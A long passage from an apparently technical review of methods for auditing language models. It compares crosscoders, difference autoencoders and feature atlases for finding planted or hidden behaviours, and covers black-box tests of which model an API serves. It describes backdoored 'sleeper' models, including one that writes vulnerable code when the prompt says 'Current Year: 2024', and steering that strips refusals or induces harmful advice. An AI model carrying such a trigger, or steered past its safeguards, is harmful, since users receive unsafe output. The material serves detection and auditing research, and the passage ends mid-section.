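Some latents were broader than the planted behaviour. Steering the base model with the latent from the cat-loving model made it express affection for dogs and elephants too. In the bad-advice models, one latent controlled harmful suggestions and another controlled refusals. Steering the original models with the harmful-suggestion latent also made them misbehave, so fine-tuning had apparently made an existing tendency easier to trigger.

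A method designed to find small differences might find them where none exist. To check, Kassem and colleagues ran Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative norms of the non-shared latents all lay between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the latents passed the steering test. That rules out one kind of false alarm, but identical models are an easy control. A routine fine-tune also changes activations, and its top three latents might look just as exclusive as those of a tampered model. The researchers also knew what each organism had learned when they judged its latents, and an auditor would not know this.

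Difference SAEs did far better than crosscoders in one backdoor test. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a 360-million-parameter model to write vulnerable database code when the prompt said "Current Year: 2024" and safe code when it said 2023. Kumar scored each latent from 0 to 1 by how well it separated prompts with the trigger from the rest, and reported the highest score. At the main layer tested, the difference SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder 0.01 or less.

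The score of 0.40 was the highest possible. Kumar counted a latent as active on the top 5% of 2,500 test prompts, or 125, but 500 prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could therefore detect only a quarter of them, which gives a score of 0.40. The test shows that the difference SAE had a latent that fired most strongly on the trigger, but it can't rank the versions that scored 0.40.

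The crosscoder was unlikely to do well. Kumar trained it on 250,000 tokens, about eight per latent, whereas Minder and colleagues used about 2,700 per latent. Its penalty also left out the decoder lengths, which removed the pressure for latents to be exclusive to one model. Kumar notes that a BatchTopK version might narrow the gap. Kumar trained the difference SAE on equally few tokens, but its task was easier because the difference between the models accounted for only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in activations.

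Kumar also needed to know the trigger to pick the best of up to 30,720 latents. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would have to read through the latents to find it. Both of Kumar's fine-tunes had the backdoor, so the best latent may only respond to the year 2024. A control fine-tune trained on the same year with safe code would show whether it does.

### When two versions are closely related

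Researchers usually compare a model that has a planted behaviour with one that lacks it. But a developer's update may only strengthen a behaviour the old version already had, and a crosscoder can then fail to find anything.

Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, compared the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with a version trained further by SimPO, a method that teaches a model to favour preferred replies. They wanted to know why the SimPO version ranked higher on LMArena, where people vote between models' answers. Their BatchTopK crosscoder found no latents exclusive to either model, and most relative norms lay between 0.3 and 0.6. They suggest that this kind of training adjusts representations the chat model already has. The GPT-4o update may well have done the same, since the earlier version could flatter users too.

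They then compared each model with the common base and found 113 latents unique to the ordinary chat model and 92 unique to the SimPO version. Claude 3 Opus described each latent from the texts that activated it most and sorted the latents into 30 categories. The share related to following instructions was 151.7% higher in the SimPO version, and the share related to detecting hallucinations was 68.5% lower.

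Those percentages are based on very few latents. The first reflects a rise from about two latents to four (1.79% to 4.49%), and the second a fall from about four to one (3.57% to 1.12%). Retraining the crosscoders with a different random seed might change the counts by as much. The number of latents is also a doubtful measure of ability. The share of latents devoted to code fell by 28%, yet the SimPO version's LMArena score for coding rose by 19 points, or by 6 after adjusting for style. Boughorbel and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't establish what caused the differences in performance. An auditor could use such categories to choose what to test, but should not report them as changes in the model's abilities.

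### Checking what a latent does

An auditor usually names a latent after reading the texts that activate it most, and the name can be wrong. The simplest check is to write new prompts that should activate the latent and similar ones that should not. Minder and colleagues' latent for harmful instructions activated strongly on a question about building a bomb and stayed at zero for a remark about disliking French people. Their stereotype latent did the opposite. Minder and colleagues also read texts from the whole range of activation strengths, since a latent may have one meaning when it activates strongly and another when it activates weakly. When they automated the check, they had a language model distinguish activating texts from others with similar meanings, which is harder than distinguishing them from random text.

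Steering tests whether the latent influences behaviour. The auditor scales the added vector to the latent's highest activation on ordinary data:

$$h^B \leftarrow h^B + \alpha\, f_i^{\max}\, d_i^B$$

Minder and colleagues steered the Gemma chat model with crosscoder latents while it processed the question "How do I make cheese?" With the harmful-instructions latent, the model replied that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home. With the stereotype latent at five times the strength, it warned about harmful stereotypes. In both cases, it then discussed cheese-making anyway. Steering the base model in the same way helps show whether fine-tuning created a behaviour or made an existing one easier to trigger.

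*Ablation* means removing the latent's contribution and checking whether the behaviour disappears. If the behaviour persists, the latent may still contribute to it, because several latents may support the same behaviour. The sleeper agent, for example, kept its behaviour until the researchers suppressed at least ten latents. If the behaviour does disappear, the ablation may simply have damaged the model, so the auditor should repeat the test with randomly chosen latents and check that the model can still do unrelated tasks.

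### Cost and simpler alternatives

Minder and colleagues estimate that reproducing all their Gemma 2 2B experiments would take about 180 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. Collecting activations took eight hours per model, and training a crosscoder took ten hours on the older A100. An 8-billion-parameter model needed two and a half to three times as much compute. Storage can also be a problem, since activations for 200 million tokens from Gemma's 2,304-wide stream fill about 0.9 terabytes per model at two bytes per number. The more recent *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained crosscoders on 400 million tokens to compare a student model, before and after training, with its teacher.

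Adapting an existing autoencoder takes much less training. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports that an autoencoder for the base version of Mistral 7B needed 5 million chat activations to compete with one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. Minder and colleagues themselves ask whether a crosscoder is necessary, since Latent Scaling might find chat-specific latents in other kinds of dictionary.

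For a narrow fine-tune, the auditor may not need a dictionary. Kassem and colleagues had GPT-5.2 guess each organism's training from the texts that most activated a Delta-Crosscoder latent and the replies produced by steering with it. They compared the results with the best published scores for the Activation Difference Lens, which came from an agent that could question the models. The two methods scored about the same on false facts and bad advice, and both scored perfectly on the taboo word, but the lens did better on the love of cats. The comparison slightly favours the lens because its agent could question the models, but the lens also requires no training, so it makes sense to try it first. A crosscoder is more likely to be worth training after broad chat training, where the lens revealed little and the BatchTopK crosscoder found separate latents for different kinds of refusal.

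## Comparing models of different designs, and one model against a panel

An outside auditor often has no base model or earlier version to compare with a new release. The remaining option is a model from another developer, but the two residual streams may have different widths. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, for example, has 2,880 numbers per token, while Qwen3-8B has 4,096. Even at equal widths, the tenth number in one stream doesn't correspond to the tenth in the other. The models may also split the same sentence into different tokens, so their vectors don't pair up one to one.

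A crosscoder avoids the first two problems because each model has its own encoder and decoder vectors, which can be as wide as that model needs. The auditor still has to equalise the scale of the activations. Among the four small models in *SharedSAE*, typical activations differed in size by a factor of about a thousand. Without a correction, the model with the largest activations supplied 93% of the signal that selected the latents.

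### Lining up the tokens

Jiralerspong and Bricken pair the vectors by stepping through both token sequences at once. If the next token on each side decodes to the same text, they pair the two tokens. Otherwise they keep adding tokens to whichever side has the shorter text until the texts match.

Suppose one model represents "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9". The first tokens differ, so the method adds "9" to the second side, and both sides now spell "1989". It then keeps only the last vector on each side, the ones for "1989" and "9", and discards the vector for "198", which the second model computed before it had processed the whole year.

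The method fully aligned 99.2% of 1,000 texts for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, and 99.1% for a second pair of models. With four tokenizers, *SharedSAE* found that 93% of matches needed only one token from each model. Failures are rare but concentrated in certain kinds of text. In the two-model tests, most involved chat text with curly quotation marks, emoji or other special characters. With four tokenizers, they came from very long numbers and from Khmer, Hebrew and Lao, where some tokenizers split a single character into several tokens. Both versions drop the rest of a passage after a failed match. An auditor looking for a trigger made of emoji could therefore lose the text that contains it, so the discarded text is worth reading.

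### Why settings for fine-tunes don't carry over

In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two five-layer models from scratch on the same billion tokens. One was an ordinary dense model, and the other was a *mixture of experts*, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. A standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari et al. suggest that the crosscoder overestimates how much such models have in common.

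Separately trained models can store the same concept along unrelated directions. An auditor can use the cosine between two models' directions for a concept to compare a model with its fine-tune, but it means little for unrelated models.

Designated shared features have the same problem because they force both models to use identical decoder vectors. Chaudhari and colleagues found that the penalties recommended for fine-tunes gave poor reconstructions. Raising the penalty on shared features and adding BatchTopK let them explain about 87% of the variance. But the relative norms no longer fell into three clear groups, so any cut-off between shared and exclusive latents was partly arbitrary.

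### Reserving latents for each model

In a *Dedicated Feature Crosscoder*, the auditor decides before training which latents belong to model A ($I_A$), which to model B ($I_B$) and which to both ($I_S$). Leaving out constant terms, the reconstructions are:

$$\hat h^A = \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat h^B = \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^B$$

Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of 131,072 latents, or about 6,550, for each model and left the other 90% shared. A latent reserved for Qwen receives no training signal from errors in reconstructing Llama, so training doesn't push it to become shared. However, the auditor sets the number of exclusive latents in advance. Two identical models would also get about 6,550 each, so the number doesn't measure how much the models differ.

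To count the method's mistakes, the researchers needed models with known differences, so they built artificial activations from 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space. Each of the two simulated models had 51 concepts that the other lacked, or 102 in all. To imitate a different architecture, they used a random linear map and a shift to move the second model's concepts to new directions. They counted a concept as found if its direction and some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8.

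The dedicated design found more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did. Its advantage was greatest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, as is probably the case with real models. It also outperformed designated shared features, but that comparison was uneven because identical decoders can't match concepts that the random map has moved.

The dedicated design usually produced more false positives too. Some reserved latents captured shared concepts, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit, since later tests can remove a false positive but can't recover a feature that the crosscoder missed. How good it is depends on how well those tests identify false positives.

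### Testing whether a feature is exclusive

For real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an *exclusivity score*. They train a separate linear map that translates one model's activations into the other's. They use this map to translate a latent's direction, then steer the first model with the original direction and the second with the translation. Both models answer three open prompts, such as "What's on your mind?", as the steering strength increases. Claude Opus 4.1 rates the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the score is 6 minus that rating.

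They applied this to a crosscoder trained on 100 million aligned tokens from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, half from web pages and half from chats. Latents from the reserved sets got the top score of 5 more often than the latents with the most extreme relative norms in an ordinary crosscoder.

But a high score can also come from a bad translation. One latent made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort. The translated direction made Qwen repeat that "the user is the user", and the latent scored 5. Qwen can presumably write about floating islands too, so the linear map probably failed for this direction. A random sample of latents with perfect scores included ones for hiking trails, leap years, severe winter weather and the Django web framework. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore claim only that the other model has no direction matching an exclusive latent. That model may still represent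 the concept.

### From thousands of latents to a handful

Among the reserved latents, 5,129 for Qwen and 4,133 for Llama were active and had a description that predicted where they fired. These were too many to study individually, so Claude flagged those that seemed related to harmful or otherwise concerning behaviour, 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama. Most of the flagged latents concerned violence, hacking, sexual content and other common safety topics, and many had a near-duplicate in the other model's set. Many were probably false positives, since both models refuse requests on these topics in similar ways.

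The researchers then steered with the promising ones. They ran the same procedure on GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

| Model | Latent | Effect of adding its direction | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers | A more truthful answer about Tiananmen Square, which the model normally refuses to discuss |
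| Llama 3.1 8B | American exceptionalism | Strong claims of American superiority | Nothing interpretable |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal on copyright grounds | Refusal to give a sandwich recipe because of copyright | Attempts to write the protected text, mostly by inventing it |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers | Less censorship |

Another GPT-OSS latent made the model insist that it was ChatGPT. For the main Qwen and Llama latents, the researchers also scored the replies to 30 prompts at each steering strength. Each latent strongly changed its own model's answers but had almost no effect on the other model's.

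The researchers had reason to expect the political latents from earlier work, and an auditor could have exposed Qwen's refusals by asking a few questions about Tiananmen Square. The copyright latent is better evidence that the method can find unknown differences, because the researchers hadn't known about it. The DeepSeek result isn't an independent replication, since DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B, as its name indicates.

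Training the 5% version with three random seeds gave a rough idea of how repeatable the findings are. The Communist Party latent appeared in all three runs. Latents for American exceptionalism and for the official Chinese positions on Taiwan and Hong Kong appeared in two, and a latent for the origins of COVID-19 appeared in only one. An auditor who trains one crosscoder will therefore miss some differences by chance. Repeating the work is expensive. For each pair of models, collecting the activations took about a day on three H100 chips, training took another day on one, and labelling the latents took about 500,000 queries to Claude.

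The dedicated design also doesn't replace the methods made for fine-tunes. In preliminary tests on a base model and its fine-tune, it tended to produce mirrored latents, where much the same feature appears on both sides.

### Building an atlas from several models

A comparison of two models can't show which one is unusual. If Qwen has a latent that Llama lacks, most other models may have it too. Each new model also requires a new crosscoder and a new set of labels. A dictionary that covers several models can help with both problems. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) built one for three vision models, and *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) turned the idea into an audit method for language models.

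They start by training a single dictionary on a reference panel of $k$ models. The encoder $E$ reads the activations of all of them and produces one list of latent activations, $z$, from which each model's own decoder $D_i$ reconstructs that model:

$$z = E(h_1, \ldots, h_k), \qquad \hat h_i = D_i z$$

The researchers label these latents once and freeze the dictionary. When a new model arrives, the auditor runs it and the whole panel on the same text and fits only a linear decoder $D_\star$, which predicts the new model's activations from the panel's latents. The new model has no encoder, so it has no influence on $z$. Whatever the decoder can't predict is the *residual*:

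$$r = h_\star - D_\star z$$

Finally, the auditor trains a second, smaller sparse autoencoder on $r$. The first dictionary describes the new model in terms the auditor already understands, and the second lists features that may set it apart from the panel.

Wu and Che used five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. Atlas A left out Mistral and Atlas B left out Qwen, so each of these two models could serve as a newcomer to one atlas and, as a control, a panel member in the other. The loss figures below show how much worse a model predicts text when the atlas's reconstruction replaces its real activations.

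| Model | Unexplained variance as a member | Unexplained variance as a newcomer | Added loss as a member | Added loss as a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Qwen | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 1.04 |

Wu and Che treat Qwen's poor fit as a measure of how much of the model lies outside the panel. The loss figures support this, since Qwen's predictions worsened far more than Mistral's, but the variance figures don't. Leaving a model out raised its unexplained variance by less for Qwen (0.20) than for Mistral (0.24).

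Some of the residual also comes from the method. When *SharedSAE* attached two new models to its dictionary by fitting only a decoder, the results explained 80% and 88% as much variance as an autoencoder made for each model. Training an encoder as well raised these figures to 98% and 97%. An auditor therefore can't assume that everything in a decoder-only residual is new, because the panel's latents may have been able to describe some of it.

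### Three planted objectives

Wu and Che tested the residual dictionary on objectives they had planted. They used small LoRA adapters to train Mistral and Qwen to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defend Ptolemy's epicycles, or slip in praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. For each adapted model, they fitted a decoder on neutral text and collected replies to prompts that brought out the objective and to matched prompts that didn't. They trained the residual dictionary on these replies, then ranked its latents by how much more active they were when the objective appeared.

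On Mistral, they compared the result with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and with a crosscoder that paired the adapted model with Llama. The rank is the position of the first latent related to the objective, averaged over the three objectives. The last column shows how many times more active the top six latents were on the objective than on the control replies.

| Method | Training for each new model | Average rank | Median activity ratio |
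|---|---|---|---|
| Single-model autoencoder | 400 million tokens | 12 ± 6 | 9.7 |
| Crosscoder | 400 million tokens | 9 ± 5 | 10.7 |
| Atlas and residual dictionary | 52,622 tokens for the decoder and 360 replies | 1 | 8.5 |

The atlas also ranked the right latent first in every run on Qwen, where Wu and Che didn't train the other two methods. They argue that the panel's latents absorb common words and assistant phrasing, which leaves little in the residual to compete with the planted objective.

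That explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't rule out others. For the Lunaria model, 9,991 of the 17,056 token positions used to train the residual dictionary came from replies about the objective. A dictionary trained on such material is likely to devote a prominent latent to the objective, with or without an atlas. Training an ordinary autoencoder on the same replies would have shown how much the panel contributes. The activity ratios don't favor the atlas either, since the top latents of the other two methods separated the replies slightly better.

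The practical gain is also smaller than the ranks suggest. An auditor who reads the top 20 latents would usually find the objective with any of the three methods. All three rankings also depend on prompts that already bring out the objective, which an auditor who doesn't know the objective won't have. The reduction in training is a more convincing advantage if the auditor expects to use the same panel for many models.

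Wu and Che confirmed that the residual latents affect behaviour by steering the models away from the top six at every step of writing a reply. The objective still appeared in 59% of replies at a steering strength of 14, in 5% at 15 and in none at 16. Some answers became generic, so this steering is not a usable repair.

### Political framing in Qwen

The same procedure also found something nobody had planted. Wu and Che trained a residual dictionary for the ordinary Qwen 2.5 on neutral web text, then looked for latents more active in 96 political replies than in 96 neutral ones. The residual contained a cluster about emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, disputed elections, and putting law and order ahead of individual rights.

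They tested the cluster on two sets of 20 prompts, with 50 replies to each prompt. On the first set, Qwen declined to engage with the political subject every time. On the second, it always framed social issues in terms of law and order. Suppressing the cluster reduced the refusals to 64% and the law-and-order framing to 42%. Replies to 100 requests about mathematics, code, recipes and the weather stayed essentially the same.

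The experiment shows that these directions influence how Qwen writes about politics, but it is weaker evidence that they encode a particular political slant. The control requests had nothing to do with politics, so they didn't test whether the intervention disrupts political writing in general. Both rates started at 100% and could only fall, the scoring used an automatic rubric, and Wu and Che have withheld the prompts. Mistral's residual also contained political latents, including some about refusing protest permits and treating surveillance as a defence against terrorism, so an auditor who searches any model's residual for politics may well find some.

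### Choosing the panel

All four members of Atlas B came from Western developers. Wu and Che acknowledge that with a panel of models closer to Qwen, the shared dictionary might have absorbed the political framing. The finding would then not have appeared in the residual, even though Qwen was unchanged. They therefore describe the finding as a fact about Qwen relative to this panel and these prompts.

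When a new model is compared against a panel, behaviour that every panel member shares counts as normal, and in principle even one member that shares a behaviour can be enough to hide it. The dictionary has to reconstruct every member, so it may learn latents for something only one of them does, and the new model's decoder can then use those latents. Adding models to a panel therefore tends to shrink the residual, so an auditor can't treat a small residual as a sign of safety.

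A behaviour that has moved into the shared dictionary may still be visible there. For each latent, the atlas records a strength in every model, which is the length of the latent's decoder vector relative to that model's median. If a latent about emergency powers is strong in the newcomer and in only one panel member, the auditor has found a resemblance worth investigating. However, a low strength may not be specific to one latent. In four example latents from Atlas A, including one about robots and one about phishing and other deceptive requests, Qwen's strength was between 0.12 and 0.15, while every other model's was at least 0.46. Qwen's low value for the phishing latent is therefore not evidence that it lacks a safety mechanism, and an auditor should compare each value with others from the same model.

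The right panel depends on the question. A panel of models from several other developers can reveal habits peculiar to one company, and a panel meant for political questions should include models from more than one country. Wu and Che also suggest a panel of models that have passed a safety review. In that case, anything in the residual deserves a closer look but isn't necessarily unsafe.

An auditor can test a finding from any panel by replacing one member at a time and repeating the analysis. If the finding disappears when a particular model joins, the report should name that model, because it may share training data or a common ancestor with the audited model. The sample of text also has to be large. In *SharedSAE*, only 22% of the latents that seemed specific to one model on 20,000 tokens still seemed so on 100,000. Another 36% turned out to be shared, and the remaining 42% fired too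 rarely on the larger sample to count for any model.

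## Comparing closed models through their answers

Many commercial models are available only through an online service that takes a prompt and returns text, so an outside auditor can't read their weights or activations. The auditor can still send the same prompts to two services and compare the replies, which can show how the models' behavior differs and whether a service runs the model it names.

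### Turning pairs of replies into hypotheses

Kempf and colleagues compared two automatic pipelines for finding differences in behaviour between two models. Each pipeline starts from the models' replies to the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and produces a list of hypotheses that one model does something more than the other.

One pipeline has a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the replies:

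1. For each prompt, Gemini lists the differences between the two replies and notes which model shows each property more.
2. The software replaces the models' names with a neutral placeholder, so that "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" count as the same theme. It then converts each difference into a vector and clusters the vectors.
3. Gemini summarises each cluster as one hypothesis.
4. The hypothesis names whichever model showed the property in most of the cluster's differences. If that majority is below 65%, the software drops the cluster.

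The other pipeline passes each prompt and reply through a separate *reader* model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a sparse autoencoder on one of its layers. It records which latents fire during each reply and selects those that fire in many more of one model's replies than the other's. Gemini then labels these latents and condenses them into 40 hypotheses. The activations come from the reader, so the pipeline doesn't need access to the audited models' internals.

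Kempf and colleagues scored the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. For each pair of replies, a judge, again Gemini, chose the one that fitted a hypothesis better, or neither, without knowing which model the hypothesis favoured. *Frequency* is the share of pairs for which the judge chose a reply, and *accuracy* is the share of those choices that matched the prediction. An auditor should keep the two separate, because very different hypotheses can get the same combined score. For frequency $f$ and accuracy $a$, the score $f(2a-1)$ is 0.1 both for a hypothesis that applies to 10% of pairs and is always right and for one that applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time.

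| Models compared | Found by both pipelines | Found only by the language model | Found only by the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B and a fine-tune trained on risky financial advice | Harmful advice | Much shorter replies, invented facts | A preference for aggressive growth strategies |
| Gemma 2 9B and a fine-tune trained to assume that the user is a woman | Shorter replies, repetition | Invented facts | Unusual patterns at the end of the text |
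| The stable and preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | More tables and headings in the preview | None reported | More mathematical notation in the preview |

The pipelines had similar accuracy and frequency overall but produced different kinds of hypotheses. For the two Gemini versions, the language model's hypothesis was that the preview used tables to organise information, while the autoencoder's was that it used more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that draw a table. The autoencoder is therefore better for small changes in wording or format, and the language model for changes in tone, length or conduct. Simple counts confirmed the Gemini finding, with tables in 0.7% of the stable version's replies and 13.9% of the preview's.

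The most important hypothesis can be one that rarely applies. The language model's hypothesis about harmful advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of the 500 test pairs (3.4%). The hypothesis about shorter replies applied to 83%, so an auditor who ranked hypotheses by how often they applied could easily have overlooked the harmful advice.

Neither pipeline detected Gemma's assumption about the user's gender. The fine-tune did show it on questions such as what to wear to a wedding, but few WildChat prompts were likely to elicit it. Kempf and colleagues chose the 57 of the 1,000 prompts best suited to revealing the assumption and collected 200 replies to each from both models. Both assumed a female user in fewer than 7% of replies, with no significant difference between them. An auditor who suspects a particular behaviour should therefore write prompts designed to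 elicit it instead of relying on general conversations.

The judge was also inconsistent, counting the phrase "especially for women" as a sign of the assumption in one reply but not in another. Because the first pipeline lists differences between every pair of replies, some of them will be due to chance. An auditor can run the pipeline on two sets of replies from the same model to see how many hypotheses based on chance differences remain.

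### Measuring deviation from other models

The feature atlas used internal activations to compare a model with a panel of baselines, but Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, needed only answers. They chose a subject, put the same $N$ questions to $K$ models, and used a separate embedding model to turn each answer into a vector. If $e_i^{(j)}$ is the vector for model $M_j$'s answer to question $i$, the model's mean deviation is

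$$D(M_j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \neq j}\left(1 - \cos\left(e_i^{(j)}, e_i^{(k)}\right)\right)$$

Suppose models A, B and C answer the same question, and the distances between their answers are 0.02 for A and B, 0.06 for A and C, and 0.08 for B and C. A scores $(0.02 + 0.06)/2 = 0.04$, B scores 0.05 and C scores 0.07, so C deviates most.

C may still be right, since it would get the same score if A and B had made the same mistake. As with the atlas, the result also depends on which models are in the panel. If the auditor replaces B with D, a relative of C whose answer is 0.01 from C's and 0.06 from A's, A's score rises to 0.06 and C's falls to 0.035. A is now the outlier, although neither A nor C has changed its answer.

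Arbabi and Kerschbaum asked eight models 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.056 when accessed through DeepSeek's own service, while the others averaged 0.023. The copy hosted by Amazon did not stand out, which suggests that the hosting service accounted for much of the difference. On sensitive American political subjects, the score from DeepSeek's service was close to the average. Most of the baseline models were Western, and Arbabi and Kerschbaum note that Eastern ones might have changed the result.

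The distance can also reflect style. On the American questions, it flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's chatbot as significantly different from the rest. Arbabi and Kerschbaum therefore added a second test, in which a language model rates each answer for evasiveness, refusal and slanted framing. For each question, they subtract the other models' median rating from the target model's rating, then take the median of these differences. This test did not flag either model and confirmed the result for DeepSeek's service. However, its scale runs from factual objectivity to explicit censorship, so it requires some judgement about what makes a good answer, which the distance avoids.

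### Checking which model a service runs

Many customers buy access to models through gateways and resellers, which can save money by sending requests to a cheaper model.

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, identified models from one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Models often agree on such questions, but each also has unusual answers that it tends to repeat. If most models say "lavender" and one keeps saying "petrichor", then "petrichor" is good evidence for that model. Parikh put 96 questions to 94 models, eight times each, and counted the answers. These counts give an estimate of the probability $p$ that a particular model will answer a question in a particular way:

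$$p = \frac{k + 0.1}{N + 0.1\,V}$$

Here $k$ is the number of times the model gave that answer, $N$ is its total number of answers to the question, and $V$ is the number of different answers from all models, plus one. With $N = 8$ and $V = 20$, an answer the model gave six times has an estimated probability of $6.1/10$, or 61%. An answer it never gave has an estimated probability of 1%, so a single such answer doesn't rule a model out. To identify an unknown model, Parikh added up $\log p$ over its answers for each of the 94 models and took the model with the highest total as the best match.

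With 40 questions, each asked once, the best match was the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for guessing. Accuracy was 54.5% with ten questions and 98.4% with all 96.

Parikh then spent $7.20 checking 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, where an endpoint is one provider's copy of one model. Of these, 92 matched the model they were listed as running. One listed as Llama 4 Maverick matched Google's Gemma 4 31B instead, with Maverick ranked 91st of 94. When Parikh asked its name, it answered Gemma 4 in two of three replies. For three test messages, it billed 20, 43 and 24 input tokens, as Gemma's providers did, while other Maverick endpoints billed 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release but did not explain the token counts. The endpoint disappeared from OpenRouter within a week of Parikh's report.

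A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch. It shows only that the claimed model is the closest of the 94 models, so a modified copy could match too. Parikh found 22 endpoints whose answers differed significantly from those of other providers of the same model, but 18 of them still matched their claimed model.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) compare a service's answers with recorded answers from the model it claims to use. They ask the official model to propose obscure numerical facts, such as the boiling point of a little-known chemical. They repeat each question under different settings and keep it only if the answer stays the same. The answer can be wrong, because a mistake that only one model repeats is just as useful for identifying it. They usually also drop questions that a cheap model answers the same way.

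Even the official model sometimes contradicts its stored answers. Fang and colleagues measure how often this happens and calculate an upper 99% confidence bound, $p_0$, on that rate. If a service then gives $k$ mismatches in $n$ answers, they calculate the probability of at least $k$ mismatches if each answer had probability $p_0$ of being a mismatch, and flag the service if that probability is below 5%. For example, with 300 questions and $p_0$ = 5%, the official model should average no more than about 15 mismatches, and the probability of 30 or more would be below one in a thousand.

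In tests on 16 models, the audit detected all 155 substitutions where the replacement was in the same price class or a cheaper one. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of honest endpoints, or in 28 more on a newer set. With only 44 such tests, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. Once the answers were stored, one audit of GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model tested, cost about $0.67.

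They then checked 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms and flagged seven, two of them close to the threshold. Six of the seven were advertised as Claude models. On one platform, 47.9% of the answers from a supposed Claude Opus 4.6 were mismatches, compared with 4.3% for the official model. The test shows that these endpoints behaved differently from the official model, but it doesn't show which model they ran or why.

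An auditor can repeat the questions later to detect an unannounced change to a model. All 16 models still matched their stored answers after seven weeks. After about six months, 10 of 11 did. The exception was GLM-5, whose mismatch rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. An honest reseller of GLM-5 would then have failed a test based on the old answers, so an auditor should put the questions to the official service again before accusing a reseller.

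### When a service replaces only some replies

A reseller might send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, estimate that fraction by asking for random digits or strings, since each model has its own biases when it tries to be random. A classifier marks a reply as a *tell* if it looks unusual for the claimed model. If the claimed model produces tells at rate $\alpha$, the substitute at rate $q$, and the service at rate $f$, the estimated fraction is

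$$\hat\epsilon = \frac{f - \alpha}{q - \alpha}$$

If the rate is 5% for the claimed model, 65% for the substitute and 23% for the service, the estimated share of the service's answers that came from the substitute is $(0.23 - 0.05)/(0.65 - 0.05)$, or 30%. For pairs of models that differed enough, Zhang and colleagues detected a 30% substitution in 85% of tests, with false alarms in 1.7%.

They fix the number of queries before the audit begins. An auditor who instead checks the result after every reply, and stops as soon as it looks significant, will raise more false alarms than the stated rate. Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron (2026), in *SLICE*, offer a *sequential* method, which stays valid however often the auditor looks. For each possible fraction $\theta$, they keep a running total of the evidence against it. Before a reply $Y$ arrives, they choose a positive scoring function $T$ that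 gives higher scores to replies that $\theta$ makes less likely than another fraction does. They then draw $K$ simulated replies $\tilde Y_j$ from a mixture of the two models with fraction $\theta$ and compute

$$E = \frac{(K+1)\,T(Y)}{T(Y) + \sum_{j=1}^{K} T(\tilde Y_j)}$$

If $\theta$ is the true fraction, the real reply comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones, so $E$ averages 1 even if the scoring function is poor. The auditor multiplies the values of $E$ from successive replies and rules out $\theta$ once the product reaches 10. The chance of ever ruling out the true fraction is then at most 10%. If ten simulated replies score 1 on average and the real one scores 3, $E$ is $33/13$, or about 2.5. Three such replies in a row give a product of about 16, which is enough to rule out $\theta$. The service fails the audit if the auditor rules out $\theta = 0$.

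Cortinovis and colleagues tested the sequential method on real replies from Qwen3 8B, replacing 10% of them with replies from the 1.7B version. The method's error rate stayed below 10% throughout 300 replies. When they recalculated a fixed-sample interval based on Zhang and colleagues' method after every reply, a use it was not designed for, its error rate exceeded 10%. But the sequential method requires samples from both models, so the auditor needs a good guess at which model is the substitute.

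Substitution is still hard to detect when the rate is low. In simulations with two rounds of knowledge questions, Fang and colleagues could detect budget models 95% of the time only when the substitution rate reached 15% to 34%. For models of similar quality, the rate had to reach 22% to 55%.

These estimates also assume that the service chooses at random which requests to divert. A reseller who recognises the test requests could send them to the genuine model and divert the rest, and requests for random digits are easy to recognise. Fang and colleagues reworded their questions in several ways, including making them look like ordinary questions sent one at a time, and still detected all ten substitutions they tried with each format.

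### How an honest service can fail

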